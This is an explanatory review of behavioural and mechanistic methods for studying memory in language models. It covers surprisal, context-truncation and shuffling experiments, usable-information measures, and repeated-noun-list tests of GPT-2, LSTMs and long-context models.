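# Behavioural and mechanistic methods for studying memory in language models

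## What memory means in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Its memory is whatever allows earlier words to change those probabilities. English verb endings give a simple case:

- The boy near the car greets the guy.
- The boys near the car greet the guy.

"The boy near the car" and "The boys near the car" differ by one letter, and both have "car" just before the verb. A model that favours "greet" over "greets" after "The boys near the car" must therefore have kept something from "boys" across three other words. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used sentences of this kind in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* to find out which parts of a network retain this information.

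The text that a model has received before the word it is predicting is the context. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual measure of how well the context prepared a model for the word that actually came is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and the unit is the bit. Every halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose that after "The boys near the car" a model gives "greet" a probability of 1/8 and "greets" 1/64 (invented figures):

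greet: −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits  
greets: −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits

The three-bit gap means that the model rates the plural verb eight times as likely as the singular one. If replacing "boys" with "boy" reverses the gap, information about the noun's number is still available when the model predicts the verb, so the comparison works as a small memory experiment.

Surprisals can be added because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So when a model splits "sparrow" into "sp" and "arrow", Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, add the two tokens' surprisals to get the word's surprisal.

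Surprisal, the negative log probability of the next word, is also the quantity that a language model minimises during training, as Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Memory in humans and deep language models*. This objective does not reward memory directly. A network learns to retain earlier words to the extent that doing so makes later ones less surprising.

Psychologists of reading also use surprisal, but to study human readers. Their working assumption, as *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) describes it, is that a word is harder for a person to read in proportion to its surprisal, which is now usually calculated with a language model's probabilities. Research on the memory of models uses surprisal to measure the model itself and assumes nothing about people.

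### Context and weights

To get "greet" right, a model needs to know that English plural subjects take verbs without an "s" and that the subject of this sentence is plural. It learned the first fact in training and stores it in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. It can get the second only from the context. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these parametric and contextual memory. It adds external memory, meaning documents that a search system fetches, but notes that these usually enter the model as part of the prompt, which makes them part of the context.

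Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, compared the two routes. They attached facts to invented words, so that no model could have learned them in training. They then either kept 50 examples in the context and left the weights fixed, or used the examples to update the weights and then removed the text. With the text in the context, all four models recalled every fact. When the models had to rely on the updated weights, recall was below 1% in every model after two update steps and at most 5% after 20. One model was updated for 200 steps and recalled 4.67%.

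That result shows that a model can retrieve a text perfectly by one route and make almost no use of the same text by the other. It covers only brief updates with one training recipe, and it does not show that weights are a poor place for facts in general, since models do know things from pretraining. The two routes can also complement each other. On a task that required the model to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them according to a learned rule, the smallest Qwen3 model in the study reached 64% with both kinds of memory after two update steps, compared with 26% with context alone and 41% with updated weights alone.

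Outside controlled settings, it is often unclear whether a correct prediction comes from the model's weights or from the context. For example, a model could complete "To be, or not to" with "be" because it learned the famous line in training, or because "be" followed "to" earlier in the prompt. Experimenters studying memory for the context therefore tend to use material that the weights cannot supply, such as random lists of nouns.

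### How earlier words reach the present one

Two network designs recur in this research. The older one, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, goes through a text one word at a time and carries the past forward in a state of fixed size. The state consists of memory cells. At each word, a cell updates its value C and passes on an output h, by rules that Lakretz and colleagues write as

Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ  
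hₜ = oₜ · tanh(Cₜ)

Here C̃ₜ is a candidate for the new value, and f, i and o are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every word. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network. While f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value. If f stays at 0.9 and nothing new is added, about 73% of the value remains after three words and 35% after ten.

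An LSTM has limited room to store information about the text it has processed. The one that Lakretz and colleagues studied had to use the same 650 cells in each of its two layers whether the text so far was ten words long or ten thousand. Once the network has overwritten something, it cannot recover it from the earlier text.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can look again. It computes a vector for each token and keeps those vectors available as the text goes on. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. At the current position, a component called an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector from every position so far, including the current one, which gives each position j a score sⱼ. The head turns the scores into weights that sum to one,

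aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

and then adds up what the positions contain, each in proportion to its weight. A transformer has many such heads, in layer upon layer, so what a head retrieves from an earlier position is usually more than the bare word: it is a representation into which earlier layers have already mixed some of the surrounding text.

Attention weights sum to 1, so the weight on each position depends on the scores of all the others. If one position scores 2 and two others score 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight. With a hundred others at 0, its share drops to about 7%, and it would need a score of about 10 to get more than 99%. A transformer can therefore pick out a single word from a long text, but only if training has produced queries and keys that score the right word well above the rest.

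*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between the designs as a trade-off between fidelity and size. A transformer stores a separate state for each token, so its store grows with the text. This growth demands more computing resources and ties the model to a maximum length, the context window. A recurrent network such as an LSTM keeps its store at a fixed size by compressing the past. Newer recurrent designs, including state-space models, do the same, and hybrids such as Jamba combine them with attention.

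### Access without use

A transformer remembers everything in its window in the sense that all the vectors are available. But memory in the sense of the opening example requires an earlier word to affect a later prediction, which availability does not guarantee. Armeni and colleagues tested this with a transformer that had the full attention mechanism but random weights. It gave repeated nouns the same surprisal as on their first appearance. The researchers argue that the architecture provides a capacity for memory, and that training determines whether the network uses it.

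A trained model can also fail to use information it has computed from the text in its context window. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 language models a test in which the correct answer depends on how far back a letter last occurred. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish the right distance from a nearby wrong one almost perfectly, even on most of the trials where the models answered wrongly. The models' own answers distinguished the two only slightly better than chance.

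The most direct way to test whether a model uses a word is to remove it. Ferrando and colleagues describe removing one token from the input and measuring its importance by how much the probability of the predicted word changes. A large change is good evidence that the token influenced the prediction. No change is weaker evidence that it had no influence, because language is redundant. In "The two boys near the car", deleting "two" may not change the model's preference for the plural verb "greet", since "boys" also marks the plural and the model might have relied on either word.

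### Terms from psychology

Much of the vocabulary of this research comes from experiments on people. Psychologists use *working memory* for the system that keeps information temporarily available for thought and action. *Benchmarks for Models of Short Term and Working Memory* (Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2018) uses this broad definition, which includes what others call *short-term memory*. Researchers who separate the terms use "short-term" for only holding information and "working" for holding it while also processing. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (Finley, 2025) puts the span of short-term memory at roughly 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal and cites an estimate of its capacity as about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person treats as one. Long-term memory covers everything older and has no known limit.

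Comparing the context to working memory and the weights to long-term memory does little harm as a description of their roles, but it is a shaky account of how they work. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has a window of 1,024 tokens, while some current models accept two million, so the "short-term" memory can hold more text than a shelf of books. Raccah and colleagues express a similar reservation about transformers with an added external store, whose designs do not correspond neatly to the types of memory in human theories.

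*Verbatim* memory retains the exact words, while *gist* memory retains their general meaning. Someone who has read "pine, oak, willow" and is asked whether "maple" was on the list can reject it by recalling the actual words. Someone who recalls only that the list named some trees may accept it. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* gives this example and describes a theory in which people store both kinds of trace in parallel and lose access to the verbatim one sooner. For language models, the terms describe the information retained, without implying two stores, and surprisal can be used to test which kind a model has kept. If it has kept only the gist of the list, "maple" should become about as predictable as "oak". If it has kept the exact words, the predictability of "oak" should increase much more than that of "maple". If it has also kept their order,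 that increase should be largest immediately after "pine".

*Load* is the amount of information that must be held in memory at once. Oberauer and colleagues report that accuracy falls with load on every test of human working memory, and that young adults reliably reproduce only three to five simple items. An LSTM might fail under load because it runs out of space to store the items. A transformer has space for every item within its context window, so if its performance falls as load grows, it must be failing to retrieve the items or to use them.

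*Interference* is impaired recall of one item because similar items compete with it. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a classic finding about interference in sentences. Speakers given the opening "the key to the cabinets" often continue with "are", as if "cabinets" were the subject. Interference is *retroactive* when later material disrupts recall of earlier material, and *proactive* when earlier material disrupts recall of later material. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, measured both with the same stream of pairs, in which the value for a category changes repeatedly, for example from "visual art: impressionism" to "visual art: baroque". Asking for the first value tests retroactive interference, and asking for the latest tests proactive interference.

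Chattaraj and Raj compared 39 models, and all of them suffered more from proactive than from retroactive interference. People in comparable experiments more often show the reverse, though the human result depends on the task. The length of a model's context window explained almost none of the variation in resistance to retroactive interference (R² = 0.003), while its number of parameters explained about half. A longer window lets a model take in more text, but it did not help a model pick one value out of several hundred competing ones.

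*Primacy* and *recency* are the recall advantages for items at the start and end of a list, respectively. Both appear in most tests of immediate human memory, which is a reason to compare how well models recall the first and last items in a list.

Forgetting with time carries over less easily to language models. In human experiments, what fills the delay matters a good deal. Oberauer and colleagues cite a study in which people repeated the word "the" for 15 seconds with little damage to their memory for three consonants, whereas counting backwards over a similar interval does real harm. A language model has no seconds between words, so experimenters can create a delay only by adding text, which may itself interfere. They can vary both the content and the length of that text.

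### Two approaches

Researchers study this kind of memory in two ways. In the *behavioural approach*, they change the input, record how the output probabilities or answers change, and infer from the pattern what the memory does. Armeni and colleagues break this down into how much detail a model retains, how much intervening text the memory survives, and whether it works as well for arbitrary material as for coherent material. In the *mechanistic approach*, researchers measure and alter the internal parts of the network to find which cells, attention heads or patterns of activity implement the memory.

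Researchers themselves distinguish behavioural from mechanistic methods. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues complained that the debate over what LSTMs learn about grammar had "mostly relied on 'behavioural' evidence", treating the network as a black box. They presented their cell-by-cell study as a complement inspired by neuroscience. Three years later, Armeni and colleagues cited that work but used a behavioural method, which they described as "akin to behavioral tests in cognitive science". They manipulated lists of nouns and measured surprisal, without examining internal representations.

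The complaint had merit. A model that chooses "greet" after "The boys near the car" may be tracking the grammatical subject or following a cruder rule, such as "agree with the first noun", that gives the same verb. A behavioural experimenter can distinguish the two with "Near the cars, the boy greets the guy", where the cruder rule gives the wrong form, but only after thinking of that rule. Some rival explanations are harder to distinguish using behaviour alone. In Gong's case, two accounts predicted the same errors and differed only in where they predicted attention would fall when a model made them.

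Looking inside a network has its own weakness, as Gong's classifier also illustrates, because information can be present in an easily readable form and still have little effect on what the network does. Lakretz and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier work that relied on classifiers alone. Mechanistic studies therefore also intervene, for instance by silencing a cell and testing whether the prediction fails. In practice, the division between behavioural and mechanistic approaches is not strict. Armeni and colleagues set out to study only behaviour, but in one control experiment they scrambled GPT-2's attention weights and ran their lists again, and most of the recall disappeared.

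## Altering ordinary text and measuring the effect on prediction

The simplest behavioural experiments on memory use ordinary text. The experimenter damages the part of a text that lies some distance before a word and checks how much worse a model then predicts that word. The steps are:

1. Choose a target word and record the probability that the model gives it with the full context.
2. Leave the last k tokens before the target alone and alter everything earlier: cut it off (truncation), shuffle it, delete words of one kind, or replace it with other text.
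3. Record the probability of the same target again.
4. Repeat for thousands of targets and several values of k, and average the change.

*Learning from Context* (2026) illustrates this with invented probabilities for the target "oven", where k is 4:

| Context | Probability of "oven" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The chef mixed the dough and put it in the | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| put it in the | 5% | 4.3 bits |
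| The dough and chef the mixed put it in the | 10% | 3.3 bits |

Removing the older words increases the prediction loss by 2 bits, and shuffling them increases it by 1 bit. So half of what these words contribute depends on their order, and the other half remains after shuffling because the text still contains words like "chef" and "dough".

Studies usually report the average surprisal over all N targets, which they call the loss, and they use natural logarithms:

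loss = −(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | context)

The unit is then the nat, about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. If "oven" were the only target, the three perplexities would be 5, 20 and 10. For small changes, each extra 0.01 nats of loss raises perplexity by about 1%.

### How much context early models used

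Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, applied this method to LSTMs they had trained in the normal way on newspaper articles or Wikipedia. They first truncated the context. Given only the last 150 tokens of a news text, or the last 250 of a Wikipedia article, the LSTM came within about 1% of the perplexity it reached with unlimited context. They called this length the effective context size and put it at about 200 tokens on average. It did not depend on the size of the network, but it did vary with the type of word being predicted. Only the last 10 tokens mattered for determiners such as "the", while infrequent words needed more than 200.

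Next they gave the LSTM 300 tokens and shuffled everything beyond a chosen distance. Shuffling words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss. Replacing those words with a random passage raised the loss, so the network was using the distant words but not their order.

A third test used target words whose only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back. Deleting all the distant text raised the perplexity of these words by 12%, while deleting only the earlier occurrences raised it by 2%. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the LSTM kept the distant past only as "a rough semantic field or topic". In other words, it had only gist memory for distant text and kept verbatim memory for recent text.

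An LSTM has a fixed-size memory, so it might lose word order because it runs out of room. In *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models*, Subramanian, Collobert and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on transformers, which keep a vector for every token. They shuffled the first 256 tokens of a 512-token passage and measured the loss on the rest. The loss hardly changed for targets more than 50 tokens past the shuffled part, so lack of room cannot be the only reason that distant word order has little effect on prediction.

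The same researchers restricted how far back attention could reach. On a corpus of books, perplexity rose from 16.95 with a 512-token window to only 20.19 with an 8-token window. Each layer can pass on what the layer below has gathered, so a 12-layer model with 8-token windows can draw on roughly 96 tokens. The result therefore does not show that eight tokens of context are nearly enough.

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used books published before 1919 to test a transformer that accepted 8,192 tokens. Average perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the most distant tokens also made no notable difference.

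Some individual predictions did depend on the distant text. Words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier became steadily easier for the model to predict as the context grew to 8,000. In one novel, the model predicted the heading "Chapter V" partly from "Chapter IV", 2,300 tokens back. When the researchers changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, which made that token thousands of times less probable.

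### Usable information

Khandelwal and colleagues altered the text only at test time, so their LSTM had not been trained on scrambled passages. A rise in loss could mean that the scrambling had removed useful information, or only that the LSTM predicted poorly on unfamiliar input. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, distinguished between these explanations by training a new model for each kind of alteration. If distant text was always shuffled in training, shuffled text is familiar to the model at test time, so any remaining disadvantage must come from the information that shuffling removed.

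Their measure builds on an earlier definition of usable information. Let V be a class of models, such as all transformers of a certain size. The usable information that a context X carries about a next word Y is

I(X → Y) = min E[−log p(Y)] − min E[−log p(Y | X)]

where E is the average over text and each minimum is the lowest loss that any model in V can reach, first without X and then with it. The restriction to a class of models matters. Suppose that a text gives a password in hashed form, meaning scrambled by a function that is very hard to reverse, and later gives the password itself. The hash narrows down the password almost completely in principle, but no efficient predictor can exploit it, so its usable information is about zero.

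O'Connor and Andreas then asked what share of the usable information an alteration removes:

share removed = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

L_full is the loss of a model trained with the distant text intact, L_none is the loss of one trained without it, and L_altered is the loss of one trained with the altered version. If the three losses were 3.00, 3.10 and 3.04 nats (invented figures), the distant text would reduce loss by 0.10 nats, and the alteration would remove 0.04 nats, or 40%, of that reduction.

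The models had GPT-2's architecture and were trained from scratch on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Each input had 512 tokens of distant text, altered or not, followed by up to 512 intact tokens. The mid-range results are for targets among the first 256 intact tokens, and the long-range results are for targets among the next 256.

| Alteration to the distant text | Removed, mid range | Removed, long range |
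|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle three-word groups, keeping each group intact | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the 512 tokens before it in the same article | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

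Word order evidently matters even in distant text, but mainly the order of neighbouring words. Shuffling whole sentences has little effect on prediction, because nearly every word keeps its neighbours. Shuffling all the words separates pairs such as a first name and surname, and at long range this removes most of the text's benefit to prediction. Earlier text from the same article was a poor substitute for the original text, even though it usually shares the same topic. This counts against the view that models use only the gist of distant text.

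Deleting words did less harm. At mid range, keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. At long range, models trained with only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted slightly better than models trained on the full text. Deleting words cannot, by definition, add usable information, and O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shortened text gave their models less opportunity to overfit, or learn accidents of the training set. Their abstract puts the loss from keeping only nouns, or from shuffling within sentences, below 15%, but their detailed results include a 20% loss from keeping only nouns at mid range and a 55% loss from shuffling within sentences at long range.

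### Why 84% and "no effect" can both hold

The 84% figure can be compatible with the finding that word order stops mattering after 50 tokens, because it is a share of a small total. O'Connor and Andreas report that extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowers perplexity by roughly 4%, or about 0.04 nats per token. Losing 84% of a gain that size would raise perplexity by about 3.5%, which would look slight in the earlier studies' plots of absolute change in loss.

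The networks also differed. The LSTM gained almost nothing from text more than 200 tokens back, so shuffling that text could hardly worsen its predictions. The transformers were trained on much more text and did benefit from distant context, so shuffling it could affect their predictions more.

The difference in training cannot explain the discrepancy. Khandelwal and colleagues noted that their measured losses were upper bounds, because a network trained on shuffled text would predict it better. Retraining should therefore make word order look less important, but the study that retrained its models found the larger effect.

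"Shuffling" also covers alterations of very different severity. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) measured how many pairs of adjacent characters survive an alteration. Turning "The scholar is typesetting" into "scholar typesetting is The" reorders the words but still scores 0.92 out of 1, because each word remains whole. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the performance of several kinds of network followed this score much more closely than the distance characters had moved. The tasks did not test next-word prediction, but there too, a model's tolerance of one kind of shuffling does not show that it ignores order in general.

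### Problems with altered text, and some remedies

Altered text can be much harder to predict simply because it is unlike the text the model was trained on. When Khandelwal and colleagues cut their trained LSTM's context to 13 tokens, perplexity rose by 25%. Another group had trained an LSTM with only 13 tokens of context and found it just 8% worse than one with unlimited context. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in training. O'Connor and Andreas found the same pattern when they repeated some of their alterations at test time only. Deleting whole classes of words then made predictions considerably worse, although models trained on text without those words had predicted well.

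Retraining solves this problem, but it shows what a kind of network can learn to use, which may differ from what an existing model does use. It also takes a lot of compute. O'Connor and Andreas needed about 100 training runs with a small model. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) also trained small models, with 20 and 55 million parameters. When the training windows were stitched together from 512-token pieces of unrelated documents, the loss stayed flat however long the windows were. With coherent windows, the loss first fell and then rose as the windows grew, so both changes came from the content of the distant text, not its length.

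For a large existing model, the practical alternative is to keep the altered input as normal as possible. Truncation shortens the text and makes it begin abruptly, and *Learning from Context* warns that either change can affect the loss. Shuffling keeps the length constant but makes the text less natural.

Redundancy in the text is harder to remove. Sun and colleagues deleted distant occurrences of a target word and found no effect if the word had also occurred within the last 2,000 tokens. The model may have retained the distant occurrences but not needed them. The LSTM's 2% rise after the deletion of an earlier occurrence is similarly ambiguous, because the network may have lost the word or the surrounding topic may have made it predictable anyway.

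Averages can also hide dependence on distant text, since most words are predictable from the last sentence or so. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, addressed this by selecting the targets. For each token they compute the long-short difference:

LSD = ln P(token | full context) − ln P(token | last K tokens)

with K set to, for example, 64. If the name of Sarah's dog has a probability of 0.8 with the full story and 0.1 with only the last sentence, the difference is ln 8, or 2.08. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens scored above 2. Fang and colleagues kept the tokens with a high difference, dropped those that remained hard to predict even with the full context, and calculated perplexity on the rest. Across nine models, this selective perplexity had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a set of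 long-context tasks. Ordinary perplexity had a correlation of −0.18.

One weakness of the selection is that it depends on a reference model. When each model chose its own key tokens, the method stopped distinguishing between models. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which uses the measure with Llama-3.1-8B as the reference, reports unstable results for documents with fewer than 10 key tokens and excludes those documents. Because the method picks tokens that benefit from distant text, it cannot show how common such tokens are.

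### Long-context models

Later models make more use of distant text than the model whose gains levelled off at 2,000 tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that the perplexity of three long-context models kept falling as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost every comparison, doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens and improved more tokens than it worsened. Distant text thus seems to help many predictions slightly and a few greatly.

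Most predictions need little context. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, looked for the shortest stretch of recent text a model needs to rank the correct next token first by a margin of at least 0.2 in probability. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on texts of up to 7,000 tokens, hiding the earlier text from attention without changing the positions of the remaining tokens. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

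That figure probably makes short contexts look more sufficient than they are, because the researchers kept only targets that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full text. More cases needed a long context under a stricter criterion, which required the short context to closely reproduce the model's whole set of next-token probabilities.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that average loss on web text kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or some 2,000 tokens, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This is compatible with the 96-token result, because even if most predictions need only a short context, a longer one can still lower the average loss by improving the rest.

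Experimenters can also alter a long document and score a model's answers to questions about it. *LooGLE v2* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 24.16 with 128,000 tokens of context and 16.04 when the researchers removed the middle to leave 16,000 tokens. The drop indicates that the model used material from the middle. It does not show whether a shorter text is in itself harder or easier for the model.

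Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, separated these effects in commercial models. One of his tests hides a few simple facts, such as where a person went, among passages from old books. When he cut the middle out of each prompt and kept 25% of the text, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.92 to 0.31. When he removed the same overall amount but took out only irrelevant text, the score was 0.95, about the same as with the full text. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern, and two smaller Claude models improved when the irrelevant text was removed. Cutting out the middle left the necessary facts intact in fewer than 1% of prompts, so those low scores reflect missing information rather than difficulty with short contexts.

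The gains in the smaller models suggest that extra text can itself reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes a test in which blank space replaced the irrelevant text. Performance still declined as the input grew longer, though less in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 than in smaller open models. Truncation can therefore lower performance by removing useful information and raise it by shortening the input. If the two effects cancel, the score stays the same even though the model was using the removed text.

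### Measuring language instead of models

A change in loss depends both on whether the distant text helps to predict the target and on whether the model uses it. Most of the studies above measure this change to study the model, but Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used the same kind of measurement to study the text.

He took a 30-token target from the middle of each document and revealed the preceding text in steps, up to 1,024 tokens. At each step he calculated how much the added tokens lowered the target's perplexity, per token added. He then repeated this with all the revealed text in random order and subtracted the result. The difference, P(d), is the per-token benefit of intact order as the context extends past distance d. Across ten collections of writing and speech in several languages, P(d) shrank roughly in proportion to 1/d. At that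 rate, the text from 100 to 1,000 tokens back contributes about as much in total as the text from 10 to 100 tokens back.

P(d) stayed positive almost 1,000 tokens back, which again seems to conflict with the 50-token limit. But Barenholtz shuffled the whole comparison text, including the words just before the target, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues left the recent words intact. When Barenholtz shuffled only one distant band, the effect fell off more steeply with distance.

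Barenholtz's main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, with Mistral-7B as a check, but he states that the models "were not the object of study". He used them to estimate how predictable a word is. To learn about a model's memory, a researcher would hold the text constant and compare models, or compare a model's performance with the best that the text allows. Barenholtz instead applied the same models to many kinds of text. The agreement between Llama and Mistral supports his reading, although both are transformers and could share a limitation.

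His control experiments show why the 1/d curve is not a forgetting curve for Llama. On sequences of random tokens, perplexity fell as the context grew, even though the earlier tokens carried no information about the later ones. A falling truncation curve is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the content of distant text. Once he subtracted the shuffled baseline, P(d) for the random tokens was close to zero at every distance, even though Llama's memory had not changed, because their order contained nothing useful for prediction.

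## Repeated word lists as a test of exact recall

In ordinary text, a model can often predict a repeated word from the topic alone, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the model has kept the word itself. Armeni and colleagues therefore tested recall with lists of unrelated nouns. In their short stories, Mary writes down a list, such as "county, muscle, vapor", before a meeting and then takes a break. The story continues with "she read the list again:" and a second list, which repeats the first exactly, reorders its nouns, or consists of new nouns.

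The measure is repeat surprisal:

repeat surprisal = 100 × s̄(second list) / s̄(first list)

Here s̄ is the mean surprisal of all nouns in a list except the first. A score of 100% means the second list was no more predictable than the first, and a score near 0% means the model predicted the second list almost perfectly. The researchers used 23 lists of ten nouns and rotated each one so that every noun appeared in every position, which gave 230 versions.

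Identical and reordered lists contain the same words, so a difference between their scores shows that the model remembers word order. Only the words in reordered lists have appeared before, so a difference between scores on reordered and new lists shows that the model remembers which words appeared, as long as topic cannot explain the difference. Topic can explain little of the difference when the lists contain unrelated nouns, such as "county, muscle, vapor".

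To test memory for topic, the researchers also used lists of nouns from a single category, such as "robin, sparrow, heron". A model that remembers only the topic should benefit when a list of birds is repeated but gain little when a list of unrelated nouns is repeated. For the category lists, the new nouns came from a different category, so the reordered and new lists differed in topic as well as in the nouns themselves.

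The design doesn't test new words from the same category as the studied ones, which would separate memory for gist from memory for exact words. After a list of trees, for example, the test could compare "maple" with "oak", only one of which was on the list. Psychologists use a similar test on people. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the finding that people who have studied "bed, rest, tired, dream" often recall "sleep", which was not on the list.

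### Exact recall and gist

The researchers compared three models. The first was the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The other two were a transformer with the same 12-layer design and an LSTM, both of which the researchers trained on a much smaller Wikipedia corpus. The table gives the transformers' median repeat surprisal for ten unrelated nouns, with 26 tokens of text between the lists.

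| Second list | Example | GPT-2 | Wikipedia transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | county, muscle, vapor | 2% | 88% |
| Reordered | muscle, county, vapor | 58% | 92% |
| New | onion, opera, attack | 96% | 99% |

Both transformers retained identity and order, but GPT-2 did so far more strongly. To convert the percentages to bits, suppose that the nouns in the first list average 12 bits each, equal to a probability of 1 in 4,096. GPT-2's 2% is then 0.24 bits, or a probability of about 85% for each repeated noun. The Wikipedia transformer's 88% is 10.6 bits, so a repeated noun is still about 2.7 times as probable as it was the first time.

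GPT-2's recall also depended less on the wording of the story. Its scores did not change when the researchers replaced "Mary" with "John", replaced the colon with a comma, or scrambled the words that introduced the lists. The same changes weakened the Wikipedia transformer's recall. In 2023, Armeni and colleagues corrected a tokenisation error that affected the Wikipedia transformer, which did not change their conclusions.

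With 26 tokens between the lists, the LSTM's surprisal fell by only about 5%, and only when the nouns in both lists came from the same category. This reduction was limited to nouns near the start of the list. With a gap of four tokens, the reduction for same-category lists ranged from 12% with three nouns to 5% with ten. For unrelated nouns, it was 5% with three nouns and 4% with five.

Reordering the nouns made little difference to the LSTM, so it had not kept their order. The researchers conclude that it stored the gist of a list. A memory for categories alone would not explain the small benefit for unrelated nouns, but the LSTM could have blended the nouns' meanings into a single summary that made each one slightly more predictable. Neither the LSTM's size nor its general skill explains its poor recall. It had 182 million parameters, more than either transformer, and its perplexity on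 Wikipedia text was close to that of the Wikipedia transformer.

### What a reader without memory for order would score

GPT-2's 58% for reordered lists looks like a partial failure to remember the words. A simple calculation shows why that reading is wrong. Imagine a reader who remembers all ten nouns and keeps track of which have already come up, but has no memory of their order. After the first noun, nine are left, so the next has a probability of 1/9. The one after that has a probability of 1/8, and so on until the last noun is certain. The mean surprisal of the nine scored nouns is

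(log₂ 9 + log₂ 8 + … + log₂ 1) / 9 = log₂(9!) / 9 ≈ 2.05 bits

This reader does equally well on identical and reordered lists. If surprisal averaged 12 bits per noun on the first list, it would average 17% of that, or about 2 bits, on either kind of repeat. GPT-2's scores correspond to 0.24 bits for identical lists and 7.0 bits for reordered ones, so it did much better than this reader when the order stayed the same and much worse when it changed.

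The conclusion does not depend on assuming 12 bits per noun. For the order-free reader to score 58%, the first list would have to average only 3.5 bits per noun. GPT-2 would then have to give each randomly chosen noun a probability of about 9% on its first appearance, which is implausible.

GPT-2 could have remembered every noun and still scored 58%, because it gave so much probability to the original order. A second imaginary reader gives 85% probability to the noun that came next in the first list and divides the other 15% equally among the remaining eight. This reader's surprisal is 0.23 bits per noun on an identical list, but 5.7 bits, or 48% of the assumed 12, wherever the order has changed. Confidently predicting the wrong noun from the list could therefore account for most of GPT-2's high score on reordered lists.

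### Longer lists, longer gaps and deeper networks

GPT-2's recall of identical lists barely changed as the lists grew from three nouns to ten, but its score for reordered lists rose. Armeni and colleagues point out that this rise would occur even with perfect memory for the words, because a longer list leaves more candidates for each position. For the order-free reader, mean surprisal is 0.5 bits with three nouns, 1.1 with five, 1.6 with seven and 2.05 with ten.

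The researchers also lengthened the text between the lists from 26 tokens to 99, 194 and 435 by continuing the story with Mary's walk in a park. GPT-2's recall hardly changed, while the Wikipedia transformer's declined slightly. Replacing the 435-token story with a passage about the sea made little difference to either model's recall.

Scrambling the words of the story had a clearer effect, raising GPT-2's surprisal for reordered lists of unrelated nouns by 8%. The researchers infer that GPT-2 used the coherence of the story as a cue for retrieving the order of the nouns, but a rise for reordered lists is not good evidence of this. A model that lost only its memory for order should become worse at predicting identical lists and better at predicting reordered ones, since it would no longer favour the original order. The rise could instead mean that GPT-2 remembered the nouns themselves less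 well, or that it favoured the original order more strongly.

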